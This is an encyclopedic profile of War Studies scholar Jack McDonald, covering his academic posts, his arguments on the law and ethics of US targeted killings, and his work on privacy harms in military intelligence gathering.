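# Jack McDonald, War Studies scholar of targeting and military technology at King's College London

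## Who is Jack McDonald, and what posts has he held?

Jack McDonald is a Senior Lecturer in War Studies at King's College London who writes on the law and ethics of war and how technology affects them. He is best known for two books on the drone strikes and targeted killings that the United States carried out under President Obama. He has since studied autonomous weapons and the data that armed forces collect to find their targets. In its staff profile *Jack McDonald*, the college describes his main interest as the philosophical questions underlying the regulation of warfare, and highlights "identification problems". These arise whenever a soldier or an intelligence analyst has to decide whether someone seen on a screen is a fighter or a civilian.

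### War Studies at King's

War Studies is the study of war by any academic method that helps, from history and political science to law and philosophy. Nobody has settled on a tighter definition. In *The Development of War Studies at King's College London*, Maiolo writes of his own department that "Frankly we don't even try to define it", and adds that its only quarrels have come from trying to. When the university or a government assessor insists on a definition, the staff fall back on the principles of the department's founder, the military historian Michael Howard. He held that war was too complex for one discipline, that studying it needed a sense of history, and that scholars should take part in current arguments about defence policy.

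King's had taught military subjects on and off since 1848, opening departments when war threatened and closing them when the money or interest ran out. The present Department of War Studies dates from February 1962 and took its first students that September. Maiolo, who joined in 2001, recalls that it had at most a dozen full-time and part-time staff in the 1980s and 1990s. By about 2016 it had 50 permanent academics, 700 undergraduates, 400 master's students and close to 200 doctoral students. Most of its staff were by then political scientists working on contemporary security, whereas most had once been historians of the world wars. The department is part of the university's School of Security Studies, along with the Department of Defence Studies, which teaches British officers at the staff college in Shrivenham.

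The department advises the British state and trains some of its officials, and some academics elsewhere think it is too close to the state. Maiolo rejects the charge and points to colleagues who fiercely criticised the "war on terror" and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. McDonald's subject came out of that period. He has studied the American drone campaign, part of the same conflicts that drove the department's growth, while also teaching and writing for police forces, militaries and officials.

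### Four terms

A *targeted killing* is a state's deliberate killing of a person it has selected in advance and does not hold in custody. In September 2011, for example, an American drone strike in Yemen killed Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen and al-Qaeda preacher whom the Obama administration had decided to kill. The definition covers any weapon, including a sniper's rifle or a bomb under a car.

The *law of armed conflict*, also called international humanitarian law, is the set of international rules on how war may be fought. For instance, soldiers may not shoot an enemy who has surrendered, whichever side started the war. One of its central rules is *distinction*, which allows armed forces to aim attacks at combatants and military objects but never at civilians. A pilot may bomb an ammunition depot but may not aim at the market down the road. The rule is hard to follow against an enemy who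 wears no uniform and lives among civilians, which is why identification takes up so much of McDonald's work.

*Just war theory* is moral rather than legal argument about when a state may start a war and how it may fight one. Most of its adherents would say that a state may fight to repel an invasion but not to seize a neighbour's oilfields, however scrupulously its soldiers behave. A strike may be lawful but morally wrong, or a lawyer and a moral philosopher may both condemn it for unrelated reasons.

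### From research fellow to senior lecturer

McDonald holds a PhD in War Studies, according to Routledge's author note for his book *Ethics, Law and Justifying Targeted Killings* (2017). The note doesn't give the university, year, thesis title or supervisor, and his King's College London profile doesn't mention the doctorate. King's is the natural guess for the university, given its standing in the field, but neither source confirms it.

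His first recorded post was at the Centre for Science and Security Studies, a research and teaching group inside the School of Security Studies. Routledge's note lists him there as a teaching and research fellow. *Jack McDonald*, an undated note from Hurst Publishers, which published his second book in 2017, lists him as a "research associate and teaching fellow", which looks like the same kind of job.

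The centre was not an obvious fit for McDonald, who wrote about drones and law. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *King's College London* describes a group that brings scientists together with specialists in politics, international relations and history. It lists the group's subjects as weapons proliferation, disarmament, the verification of arms agreements, nuclear and space security, and terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Maiolo reports that most of the centre's money came from research and training on weapons of mass destruction. The centre also ran a master's course to teach scientists security studies, with five or six students a year. McDonald shared his colleagues' interest in how well rules deal with technology.

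King's does not say when McDonald became a lecturer. He was a Senior Lecturer, the grade above lecturer at many British universities, by the time his third book, *What Is War For?*, came out in 2023, so he was promoted at least once between his second book and his third.

He later directed the centre, but his King's College London profile doesn't list when his term began or ended. In May 2021, King's announced in *King's Centre for Science and Security Studies welcomes new leadership* that Hassan Elbahtimy and Filippa Lentzos would take over as co-directors from Christopher Hobbs and Matthew Moran. McDonald was still a fellow in 2017 and isn't mentioned in that handover, so his term almost certainly began after it.

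In June 2026 King's College London still listed McDonald as Director at the top of his profile, but as "formerly" the Director in the biography below. The biography is the better guide because it has been updated. An older version of the profile had the same heading, but its biography didn't include the word "formerly", his third book or his newer research post. The heading appears to be left over from that version.

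It is less clear who runs the centre now. *Hassan Elbahtimy*, an undated biographical note from the London defence think tank RUSI, names Elbahtimy as the centre's Director. The note could date from the 2021 arrangement, so it does not show that he succeeded McDonald.

### The Leverhulme Centre for Research on Slavery in War

In a newer role, some way from his work on drones, McDonald co-leads a strand of research called "Reconceptualising" in the Leverhulme Centre for Research on Slavery in War, a joint venture of King's and the University of Nottingham. King's College London announced the centre on 9 April 2025 in *New £10m centre to improve understanding of the role of slavery*. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, chose it as one of three winners of that year's competition and will fund it for ten years. Maeve Ryan, a historian in the Department of War Studies, directs the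 centre. Nottingham's part of the work is based in the Rights Lab, which specialises in modern slavery.

King's College London's *The Leverhulme Centre for Research on Slavery in War* lists forced labour, child soldiers, sexual exploitation and trafficking among the forms of wartime slavery. The centre's founders start from the claim that nearly 90 per cent of recent armed conflicts have involved some form of slavery. They want to know how it takes hold in wartime, how armed groups and states use it for military ends, and whether researchers could forecast it early enough for governments to act.

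That breadth is why the project needs McDonald's strand. King's Digital Lab's *Research Strand 1* describes the aim as developing formal taxonomies and shared vocabularies for "war" and "slavery", on which a second strand will base its rules for coding data. Suppose two researchers read the same account of a militia that abducts boys and makes them carry ammunition. If one records it as slavery and the other as forced recruitment, their totals will differ, and any forecasting model trained on the combined data will work poorly. A narrower definition of slavery, or a broader one of war, could also lower the figure of 90 per cent.

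King's Digital Lab, which builds the centre's data systems, also names McDonald as a co-investigator on its *Slavery in War* project. King's describes his part in the centre as research on slavery, war and political order in world history. The work is related to his earlier interests, since deciding what counts as slavery is a problem of classification, as is deciding who counts as a combatant. He also continues to work on the older subject and is working towards a book on data ethics in armed conflict.

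### Teaching

King's College London lists two courses under his name, "Dirty Wars" and "War, Technology, and Innovation". Both have codes starting with seven, which indicates master's level in the English system. The older profile also listed "The Experience of War", which has a first-year undergraduate code.

His areas of doctoral supervision are broader than his books suggest. King's College London's *Doctoral supervision* lists drones, emerging technology, military innovation, strategic studies, the ethics of war, international law and the governance of technology, among others. He was not taking new doctoral students as of June 2026. Outside the university he has taught public policy and national security to police officers, civil servants and armed forces in several parts of the world.

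### Commissioned research

The earliest dated work on McDonald's King's College London profile is "Ambiguous Warfare" (2014), a policy paper he wrote with Andrew Mumford for the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the Ministry of Defence's in-house think tank. Mumford, a political scientist at Nottingham, had published a book on proxy warfare the year before, which drew the think tank's attention.

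The commission's subject was ambiguous warfare, which the University of Nottingham's *Not just for the generals* describes as the use of economic coercion, disinformation, proxies, terrorism and crime by a state or group in ways that blur the line between civil disorder and military conflict. Mumford's example of hybrid war, a closely related idea, is Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. Armed men in Russian uniforms without insignia took over Ukrainian government buildings while President Putin denied that they were his troops, which created a large-scale identification problem. The denial was implausible, but it left other governments with an awkward choice between accepting it and risking a war.

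The think tank wanted the report for the government's 2015 Strategic Defence and Security Review. Nottingham presents the report as a contribution to that review but does not identify any passage in the review that came from it, so its influence is hard to judge. Nottingham's account also describes the work as Mumford's alone and does not mention McDonald. Mumford later advised NATO bodies, one of which adopted his definition of hybrid war, but nothing connects McDonald with that work.

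King's names four other organisations for which McDonald has produced policy research. His profile gives a title and date for only one of the four pieces, a February 2018 paper on drones and the European Union for Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute. The work of the other three organisations gives some idea of his subjects, but not of what he wrote.

- The United Nations Mine Action Service coordinates the clearing of landmines and other explosives left behind by war.
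- Airwars records civilian harm from military action. For Russia's intervention in Syria alone it had documented over 4,000 incidents by March 2022 and collected the names of 11,181 civilians reported killed.
- The All-Party Parliamentary Group on Drones is an informal group of British parliamentarians. The All-Party Parliamentary Group on Drones (2018) published an inquiry into how Britain works with its allies on armed drones, with recommendations for making those operations more transparent and accountable to Parliament. King's does not specify whether McDonald's research fed into that inquiry or another.

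### Co-authors, editors and colleagues

In its profile of McDonald, King's names only one co-author, Mumford. The two are now colleagues again at the Leverhulme Centre for Research on Slavery in War (2025), which introduced both as members of its team that October.

McDonald's chapter on distinction in electronic attacks appeared in a 2017 volume on the ethics of cyber warfare, edited by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Ludovica Glorioso. His chapter on autonomous agents and command responsibility appeared in a 2019 handbook edited by James Gow, Ernst Dijxhoorn, Rachel Kerr and Guglielmo Verdirame. The Science and Security Programme's *SNT Really makes reality* lists Gow, Kerr and Verdirame as King's academics who together ran a project on how new technology challenges international law.

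Matthew Ford and Steven Feldstein edited the 2025 Carnegie Endowment collection that includes McDonald's piece on digital informants. Ford also discussed war in the smartphone age at a book launch hosted by the Centre for Science and Security Studies. King's lists the launch on McDonald's profile, along with a talk by James Patton Rogers on the history of drones and precision warfare, but these listings don't mean that either speaker is McDonald's co-author.

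## When does he think targeted killing can be defended?

In his first book, *Ethics, Law and Justifying Targeted Killings*, McDonald argues that the United States can defend its targeted killings only as acts of war. Even then, it cannot defend some of them, because the defence also depends on who is accountable for the killing. In his second book, he asks what sort of war this could be when the enemy is not a state and many lawyers doubt that the war exists.

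### The Obama administration's case

The campaign started under George W. Bush. In November 2002, a CIA drone over Yemen killed Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harithi, al-Qaeda's leader there, and five other men in his vehicle. In *Enemies Known and Unknown*, McDonald (2017) counts al-Harithi as the first person the United States targeted and killed "beyond the battlefield" in its war with al-Qaeda.

Under Obama such strikes became routine. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeted Killings* cites a New America Foundation study finding that he authorised nearly four times as many strikes in Pakistan in his first two years as Bush had in eight. Nobody has a firm count of the dead. The Georgetown law professor Rosa Brooks, in *Cross-Border Targeted Killings*, gives estimates of 3,000 to 4,000 people killed in Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and perhaps a few other countries. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism,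 whose figures McDonald uses, put civilian deaths between 2002 and 2015 at 488 to 1,073.

In domestic law, the administration relied on the Authorization for Use of Military Force, which Congress passed days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The law lets the president use force against those he determines were behind the attacks and anyone who harboured them. In international law, the administration argued that the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, the Taliban and "associated forces", so the law of armed conflict governed the strikes. It also claimed a right of self-defence, including on the territory of a state "unwilling or unable" to deal with the threat itself.

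McDonald points out that a government can claim both self-defence and armed conflict, but that the two set different limits. Self-defence is a response to an imminent threat, and some lawyers find it hard to apply to a campaign that lasts for years and spans continents. An armed conflict lets a state do much more, since its forces may attack an enemy fighter who is asleep or driving to lunch.

In May 2013 Obama issued the Presidential Policy Guidance, a classified set of limits and procedures for drone strikes outside war zones, and defended the policy in a speech the next day. *The Kill Chain, Unredacted* recounts that the public saw the full document only in 2016, after a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union. The standards the administration published required a legal basis for each strike and a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans. Officials also had to conclude that the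 local government could not or would not act, and that they had no reasonable alternative. In the speech, Obama applied the high threshold he had set for killing American citizens to foreigners as well.

How much this restrained anyone depends on what "imminent" means. A Justice Department white paper that leaked three months before the speech stretched the word far beyond its ordinary meaning by saying that the government did not need clear evidence of a specific attack in the immediate future.

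### Comparing the defences

International lawyers ask whether a strike broke the rules between states, constitutional lawyers ask whether the president had the authority and respected citizens' rights, and just war theorists ask whether the strike was morally right. A defence that works in one field may rest on an assumption that people in another field reject. Without trying to settle these debates, McDonald works out which principles each discipline's defences need and compares them to see whether the administration's position was cohesive or hypocritical. A government that called a man an enemy soldier in court, but said on television that he was a murderer who got what he deserved, would risk failing this test even if each audience accepted what it heard.

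His conclusion that targeted killing can be defended only in war rests on a contrast he draws in the second book. In peacetime, a state that kills someone without good reason violates that person's right to life. Killing is part of war, and the law of armed conflict permits far more of it. In a targeted killing, officials choose a person, often months in advance, and then look for a chance to kill him. The rules of policing allow almost no selection of this kind. Police may shoot a gunman to stop him firing, but they may not draw up a list of gunmen to shoot later. In war, soldiers may plan to kill a particular enemy commander because he is liable to attack as a member of the enemy's forces, whatever he is doing at the time. They must still distinguish military targets from civilians, have a military reason for the attack, and avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain.

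The conclusion is a conditional one. If the United States was not at war with the people it killed, the defence collapses.

McDonald's second condition concerns responsibility. He argues that the administration's defence does not cover "pattern of life" killings by the CIA, which are strikes on people whose names the Americans may not know but whose behaviour over time looks like that of fighters. He says the armed forces could defensibly use the same method because they have different standards and mechanisms for assigning responsibility.

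That seems right in principle. We let soldiers kill partly because they belong to an institution that is supposed to punish them when they kill wrongly. But the argument then depends on how well military discipline works in practice, and the CIA has some accountability too. As McDonald says in the second book, both organisations answer to the White House, and Congress controls their funding.

### Al-Awlaki as a suspect and as an enemy

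The case of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen killed in Yemen in September 2011, best shows what the choice of framework changes. He was born in New Mexico, earned an engineering degree in the United States and became an imam. He condemned the 11 September attacks in the national media, although the authorities suspected him of ties to the hijackers. He later moved to Britain and then to Yemen, where he became involved with al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula. Obama decided on 5 February 2010 that he was a lawful target.

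Anwar al-Awlaki can be seen first as a criminal suspect. The government says he helped to plan attacks on Americans, so it needs evidence that would persuade a court, and it has to try to arrest him or get Yemen to do so. Agents may kill him only if he immediately threatens someone's life. The Constitution forbids the government to take a citizen's life without due process of law, and a secret decision by the president and his advisers is a poor substitute for a trial. On this view the strike was an execution, and his father, Nasser, had sued to prevent what he called an extrajudicial death sentence.

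To justify the strike as an act of war, the government has to show that an armed conflict exists and that the target belonged to the enemy's forces. Officials said that he led external operations for al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch, which would make him something like an enemy officer, who can be shot at without first being convicted of a crime. His citizenship does not protect him either, since American courts have long held that a citizen who joins the enemy's forces can be treated as an enemy.

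McDonald compares al-Awlaki with Gaetano Territo, an American citizen whom US forces captured in Italy during the Second World War while he was serving with the Italian army. They could easily have killed Territo in battle without learning his nationality, and his citizenship became a legal question only once he was a prisoner. Senior officials knew who al-Awlaki was and discussed whether they could lawfully kill him. The principle is the same in both cases, but in 1943 no one had to apply it to a named individual, and no one doubted that there was a war.

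The administration did not rely on the war framework alone. In a 2012 speech summarised by the Council on Foreign Relations, the attorney general, Eric Holder, said that the government could lawfully kill a citizen abroad if the citizen posed an imminent threat, capture was not feasible, and the government followed the law of war. A soldier attacking an enemy headquarters would not normally have to meet the first two conditions. They seem to have been borrowed from policing and self-defence to reassure people who did not accept that this was a war.

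His father's lawsuits, one before the strike and one after it, both failed.

### A war without a country

*Enemies Known and Unknown* is about the condition on which the first book's defence of targeted killing depends. McDonald wants to explain how the American government came to believe that it was in a transnational armed conflict, and how that belief led to missile strikes. He says at the outset that he is not proposing a legal standard.

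One of his comparisons shows why the category matters. In 2006 an American F-16 dropped two bombs on a house in Iraq and killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq. The killing caused much less controversy than that of al-Harithi, although both men were senior figures in the same movement and neither died in a battle. Iraq was plainly in an armed conflict in 2006, whereas Yemen in 2002 was not, so the strike on al-Harithi could count as an act of war only if the conflict with al-Qaeda extended to him there.

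The law recognises two kinds of armed conflict. International conflicts are between states, and almost any use of force between them starts one. Non-international conflicts involve at least one armed group and have a higher threshold, which excludes riots and ordinary crime. The usual test, which the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set out in the case of Duško Tadić, is whether there is "protracted armed violence" involving organised armed groups. Al-Qaeda is not a state, so any conflict with it must be non-international. But lawyers developed that category mainly for civil wars, which are fought in a particular place.

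McDonald's central claim is that law helps to constitute war, meaning that legal rules and opinions are part of what makes a war exist. In the same way, the rules of chess restrain the players but also make checkmate possible. In the American case, Congress authorised force, the Supreme Court accepted that there was an armed conflict, and government lawyers wrote opinions on whom the president could kill. The armed forces and the CIA then organised themselves around those opinions. McDonald sums up the practical result as "No memo: no missile", since a strike depended on a legal opinion.

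### The objection that there is no such war

Critics reply that the United States cannot create an armed conflict by acting as if it were in one. Philip Alston, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, holds that whether an armed conflict exists depends on objective criteria and the facts. By those criteria the American claim has three weaknesses: al-Qaeda may be too loose a network to count as an organised armed group, the violence outside Afghanistan and Iraq was sporadic, and the supposed conflict has no territory. *Article 51 Self-Defence Against Individuals* adds that states that want to carry out targeted killings have a reason to stretch the definition of armed conflict to cover them, because human rights law prohibits arbitrary killing.

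McDonald replies that the criteria are less objective than they sound. A committee of the International Law Association concluded that armed conflict is a social construct with no scientific test, but also that its existence depends on objective criteria. He doubts that both claims can be true. He also asks who would apply the criteria. The United States can veto any resolution of the UN Security Council, and it accepts the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice only case by case. No court can overrule its view that it is at war.

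This is a good account of power, but it doesn't support the legal claim. Courts apply vague standards all the time, and the Yugoslav tribunal applied this one. The American answer isn't correct just because nobody can force the United States to accept a different one. McDonald warns that a state could pass off any violence as armed conflict if its word were enough. He also requires political hostility, organised violence and institutions that really do follow the rules of war, but a determined government could supply all of those by itself.

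The law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell makes a more practical objection. She argues that terrorism is crime, and that away from real battlefields states should arrest terrorists instead of killing them. McDonald answers that she offers no compelling evidence that policing could work against people who deliberately settle where no government can reach them. Alternatives to targeted killing may also be worse for local people. Pakistan's 2009 army operation to clear militants from South Waziristan, for example, displaced hundreds of thousands of civilians. McDonald's answer somewhat weakens the claim that arrest is always possible, but it doesn't show that the law of armed conflict applies wherever arrest is difficult.

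Even people who accept that the war exists may struggle to work out which war a given strike belongs to. In August 2009 a CIA drone killed Baitullah Mehsud, the founder of the Pakistani Taliban, together with his wife and several others. Mehsud was in contact with al-Qaeda but was not a member. The Americans might have killed him as part of their war with al-Qaeda, to protect their troops in Afghanistan, in self-defence, or as a favour to Pakistan, whose government he was fighting. Each has a different legal basis, and the public cannot tell which one applied, which is a difficulty for a defence of targeted killing that relies on accountability.

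### What the United States owes to bystanders

Even if the strikes are lawful, their morality depends on what a state owes to foreigners. In 2013 an American strike hit a wedding convoy near Radda in Yemen, killing between twelve and seventeen people, at least eight of them civilians. Unnamed American sources said the target was a mid-level al-Qaeda leader, who was wounded but escaped.

In an ordinary war, the civilians who die usually belong to one of the countries fighting, but the wedding guests belonged to neither side. McDonald calls such people effectively bystanders, and argues that their deaths make the American campaign incompatible with cosmopolitanism, the view that every person counts equally whatever their nationality. He argues that the campaign fails even a deliberately weak version of this view, from the philosopher Cécile Fabre, which asks citizens and officials to avoid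 taking part in organised practices that seriously harm distant strangers. It is compatible only with what he calls pluralism, the view that states have their main duties to their own people and may fight to protect them, so long as they keep the harm to others as low as they can. So anyone who defends the strikes has to accept that an American official may rightly give less weight to a Yemeni life than to an American one.

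### Individuated warfare

McDonald calls this way of fighting "individuated warfare". Its practitioners treat the enemy as a set of individuals whom they have to pick out one by one from the surrounding society. The United States killed individuals in earlier wars too, as in April 1943, when American pilots shot down the aircraft carrying Admiral Yamamoto, the commander of Japan's Combined Fleet. But that was a small part of a war of fleets and island landings, and the navy secretary is said to have consulted churchmen about it first. Against al-Qaeda, finding and killing individuals is the main effort. It depends less on any particular weapon than on a bureaucracy that can gather and sort enough information to identify people on the other side of the world.

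The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou objects that this kind of killing is hunting, because the person who kills runs no risk. McDonald replies that the rules of war regulate killing and have never required a fair fight. Hannibal's army surrounded and slaughtered the Romans at Cannae while losing few men, and generals have admired him for it ever since. Artillery crews also kill people who cannot shoot back.

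A harder problem for individuated warfare is that once a government says it is killing a man because of what he in particular has done, people will ask to see the evidence, as they would at a trial. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, *Targeted Warfare* also says that attention to facts about individuals encourages demands for something like criminal justice. The lawsuits over al-Awlaki support this point. No one could have filed a similar suit on behalf of a German infantryman in 1944, because infantrymen were not individually listed as targets.

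### Decapitation, repression and attrition

A strike also has to be of some military use. The law of armed conflict allows killing only where it is militarily necessary, so targeted killing that achieves nothing is illegal. What targeted killing achieves depends on its aim.

Audrey Cronin, a specialist in terrorism, studied 457 terrorist groups and identified six ways they end. One is decapitation, in which a state removes the leaders and the group falls apart. Another is repression, in which the state crushes the group with overwhelming or indiscriminate force. Cronin thinks decapitation will not finish al-Qaeda, and that the drone campaign has turned into repression by remote control.

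McDonald thinks neither label fits. The Americans were killing far more people than just the leaders, but they were also trying to tell fighters from civilians, which repressive states generally don't try to do. He prefers to call it attrition. A terrorist group can easily replace a recruit with a rifle, but bomb-makers, forgers and trainers take months or years to develop their skills. If a state kills or captures them faster than the group can train new ones, it will wear the group down, even if no single death is decisive. He leaves open whether this will work against al-Qaeda, and doubts it will change the political conditions that produced the group.

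### Lawful but awful

Unlike the administration's other critics, Brooks finds its reading of the law of armed conflict plausible and sees no logical reason why only states should be able to fight armed conflicts. But she borrows the phrase "lawful but awful" to describe the campaign, which she thinks damages democratic control and the rule of law and is also bad strategy.

Brooks's best evidence is that Congress, even in the week of the 2001 attacks, refused the Bush administration's request for authority to "deter and preempt any future acts of terrorism or aggression". It authorised force only against those responsible for the attacks and those who had harboured them. By 2013 the United States was striking members of groups such as al-Shabaab in Somalia, on the theory that they were associates of al-Qaeda. Some of these groups did not exist in 2001, and the government would not publish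 a list of them. Brooks objects that the executive used interpretation to take the open-ended power that Congress had withheld, though she does not call the strikes clearly illegal.

McDonald partly answers this by noting that Congress can defund the strikes or restrict them by law at any time, and that it has used its control of the budget to obstruct Obama's plan to move drone strikes from the CIA to the military. If Congress has lost control of the war, it has done so by choice, and Brooks would probably agree, since she accuses both parties of cowardice.

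McDonald is, if anything, more pessimistic than Brooks about the rule of law. Brooks thinks the government has stretched the law, which implies that Congress and the courts could correct this. McDonald argues that Obama made a steady level of killing normal by keeping to the rule of law, and he finds this in some respects more troubling than the abuses under Bush. Torture was a scandal that the government eventually gave up, but killings that lawyers have reviewed are much easier to repeat.

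### Reviews

Journal reviews of the two books seem scarce. *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College, called *Enemies Known and Unknown* "thoroughly researched, balanced, and well-written" and recommended it to officers facing new forms of war. The publisher chose that passage for its website, so the full review may include criticisms that the passage leaves out.

*Transnational war and international law*, a post on the blog Geographical Imaginations, reviews the second book briefly and mostly favourably. It singles the book out from many others in the field for its attention to how law and violence are entangled and its interest in individuated warfare. It expresses reservations about the idea that the United States sees itself as upholding international law, and cites historical work on how often the country has exempted itself from rules it enforces on others.

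McDonald's best response is his treatment of torture. Bush's lawyers went to great lengths in their memos to define waterboarding and similar methods as legal, and he takes this as evidence of how much the law mattered to them. The memos certainly show that officials wanted legal cover. But a government that cared only about keeping its staff out of court would have asked for the same memos, so we can't tell from them whether Bush's government cared about the law for any other reason.

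## Does it matter morally how armed forces learn whom to attack?

An army that targets individuals, as the United States did against al-Qaeda, has to know a great deal about the people they live among. McDonald thinks that gathering this knowledge can itself wrong people, and that philosophers who write about war have mostly overlooked this. He argues this in *Information, Privacy, and Just War Theory* (2020), published in Ethics & International Affairs.

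### The argument

McDonald starts from a duty to know. He borrows an example from the philosopher Holly Smith, in which a military leader's lieutenants recommend bombing a compound that might house enemy soldiers. The leader has to find out whether enemy soldiers are there, and whether civilians are, before ordering the bombing.

No leader can identify targets alone. Someone has to fly the drone, translate the intercepted calls and keep files on who lives in the compound. In pitched battles between armies, a soldier could usually tell from uniforms whom to shoot at. Against guerrillas who dress like everyone else, he depends on what others in his organisation have found out.

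Armed forces often learn whom to attack by violating people's privacy. A *privacy harm* is a harm that comes from collecting, processing or sharing information about people. McDonald uses the legal scholar Daniel Solove's scheme, which sorts the harmful activities into four groups: collecting information, processing it, spreading it and intruding on someone's personal life. Processing can do harm even when the original data is anonymous. In "person reidentification", for example, analysts combine video feeds or data sets to track one person, and the data also covers large numbers of nearby civilians.

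McDonald concludes that if soldiers can act rightly only by relying on information that someone caused harm to get, anyone judging their actions has to consider that harm too. Just war theorists have rarely done so, partly because they like to argue about cases in which everyone agrees on the facts. When they do discuss uncertainty, they ask how sure a soldier must be before he shoots, and seldom ask where his information came from.

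His main example is Iraq. By 2007, the American-led coalition was collecting biometric records of Iraqis, such as fingerprints, to find and track insurgents. Campaigners wrote to the US defense secretary, Robert Gates, alleging that this broke international privacy standards. The US Army recognised that the records could become a "hit list" if one side in Iraq's sectarian conflict got hold of them. The database reportedly covered three million people by the time the Americans withdrew. They kept it, and a political dispute followed over who owned it.

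### Reductivism

*Reductivism* is the view that the same moral principles justify killing and other harms in war as in peacetime. Its supporters reject the traditional theory that Michael Walzer set out in *Just and Unjust Wars*, which gives soldiers on both sides an equal right to kill each other, whichever side is in the wrong. In *The Ethics of Killing in War*, McMahan (2004) uses one of Walzer's examples against him. A bank robber who shoots a guard reaching for a gun cannot plead self-defence, because he had no right to rob the bank. McMahan thinks a soldier in an unjust invasion is in much the same position. His government may have deceived him or forced him to fight, but that at best excuses him and does not make the killing permissible.

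On this view, people keep their rights when war breaks out and lose them only through something they do, such as being responsible for a wrongful threat. McDonald says this can't account for wartime surveillance. For example, an Iraqi shopkeeper who has threatened nobody has done nothing to lose his right to privacy, but the coalition takes his fingerprints because it doesn't yet know who the threats are. It would learn very little by fingerprinting only known insurgents.

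McDonald's other objection is that the people a state watches in war have no say in how it weighs their privacy against another population's security. A government that spies on its own citizens has to balance their privacy against their own security, and they often have some way to challenge the result. McDonald describes the law of armed conflict as basically silent on the wartime case. Human rights law doesn't help the people being watched much either. Rosenzweig and Pacholska, in *The use of facial recognition for targeting under international law*, find that the right to privacy does not rule out using biometrics in hostilities. McDonald thinks the relationships between states and the people they watch in war are too unlike those of peacetime for a reductivist to explain both in the same way.

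### Individualism

Individualism about war comes in two forms. *Descriptive individualism* is the view that a war consists entirely of the acts of individuals. *Evaluative individualism* is the view that only individuals' well-being matters morally, so harm to a group matters only as harm to its members.

McDonald argues against the descriptive form because intelligence work is too tangled to break down into individual acts. A report may pass through dozens of analysts and several automated systems before a pilot receives coordinates. Nobody can match a particular intrusion to the decision it made possible, and machines capture some of the data without anyone choosing to collect it.

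He argues against the evaluative form on the grounds that privacy is a social good. If everyone in a town believes the army is listening to their phones, the town as a whole has lost something, and he doubts that we can measure that loss by looking at residents one by one.

### The account he prefers

McDonald favours the traditional theory, which treats war as a special activity with its own rules and applies to states, armies and societies as well as individuals. Traditionalists already accept that war permits killing that would otherwise be murder. They can similarly argue that because a state needs intelligence to fight, it may use surveillance that strikes a new balance between privacy and security, even for people who are not its citizens.

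He admits this account has problems of its own. Walzer says combatants lose their immunity because they have made themselves dangerous, but the shopkeeper isn't dangerous. McDonald suggests three ways to justify the harm to him. It could count as collateral damage. It could fall under the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes allows people to cause harm they foresee but do not intend. Or, "in an odd sense", insurgents who hide among civilians could be using them as informational human shields.

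The first two suggestions fit poorly. When a bomb aimed at a barracks kills a passer-by, the attackers would have been just as satisfied with an empty street. But an army that takes a whole city's fingerprints intends to take those of harmless people, because that is how it rules them out. The third suggestion at least explains why the army has to look at civilians at all, although human shields do not normally lose their rights because of someone else's actions.

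### How much should an army collect?

In peacetime, the usual view is that officials should collect only the information they need for a given purpose, which McDonald calls the "minimal" preference. In war the preference is "maximal", because a commander has a duty to find out what an attack will do and to reduce uncertainty as far as possible. If nobody counts the privacy harms, there seems to be no moral reason ever to stop collecting.

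Once we count them, we face what McDonald calls the "privacy/targeting trade-off". Suppose an army is looking for a bomb-maker in a town of 50,000 people and could obtain everyone's phone records. Taking the records would intrude on almost 50,000 people who have done nothing wrong, but without them the army is more likely to kill the bomb-maker's cousin by mistake or lose soldiers to the next bomb. Being killed is so much worse than being spied on that the army should apparently take the records, and the same reasoning would justify taking almost anything else. McDonald sees that this logic leads to a total loss of privacy rights in war. He asks whether militaries should hold back but sets no firm limit, and he expects even a traditionalist will have to permit a wide range of intrusions.

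The logic depends on more information leading to fewer wrongful deaths. That may be true of any one strike, but an army with records on a whole town will also find more people to suspect. The CIA's "pattern of life" strikes required a great deal of surveillance. Better data could make each strike more accurate but also increase the number of strikes, so the total number of civilians killed could rise or fall.

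McDonald uses *contextual integrity*, an idea from the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum, to explain why some uses of data are worse than others. Nissenbaum argues that every social setting has norms about what information is appropriate there and about who may pass it to whom. Breaking either kind of norm violates contextual integrity. For example, a patient expects her doctor to discuss her illness with a specialist but not with her employer.

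McDonald concludes that the needs of war may make it appropriate to collect biometric records, but that those needs fade when the war ends, and the harm of keeping the records may then outweigh the benefit. On that reasoning, the Americans needed a new justification to keep the Iraqi database.

His second case is from Syria, where the government, in coordination with Russia, asked the United Nations for the coordinates of healthcare facilities, ostensibly to avoid hitting them. The UN handed them over, although there was already good reason to accuse both governments of deliberately attacking healthcare in rebel areas. Relief groups could in theory refuse to take part, but they reported heavy pressure from donors and UN officials. Many facilities came under attack, and a UN inquiry later found it "highly probable" that the Syrian government or its allies had carried out air strikes on some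 of them. McDonald calls militaries and intelligence agencies "serial context corruptors" because they give so little weight to the purpose for which people first shared information.

Syria is the weaker example. A hospital's location is not private in any ordinary sense, and the UN's finding about who bombed the hospitals does not establish that the bombers used the list. The main wrong was the bombing, which a reductivist would condemn as readily as McDonald does. But aid workers have to decide whether to share their data before they know how the recipient will use it, and a norm about where such data may go would help them more than condemning the bombing afterwards.

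### How a reductivist could answer

Nobody seems to have published a reply to the article, but a reductivist could answer it by pointing to peacetime emergencies. After a bomb goes off at a railway station, the police may obtain the phone records of everyone who was nearby. In an epidemic, health officials may trace the movements of people who have done nothing wrong. None of these people has lost any rights by threatening someone. Officials infringe their privacy because doing so harms each person only slightly and is meant to prevent a very large harm. The same principle could cover the Iraqi shopkeeper. War would change the facts, and so how much intrusion the principle permits.

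McDonald could reply that the shopkeeper has no court to complain to. But this doesn't distinguish war from peace, because, as he says himself, people usually can't challenge a foreign government's spying in peacetime either. A reductivist can also treat the lack of a court as a reason to object to the surveillance. McDonald is right that states at war decide the balance on their own, but it doesn't follow that they are entitled to.

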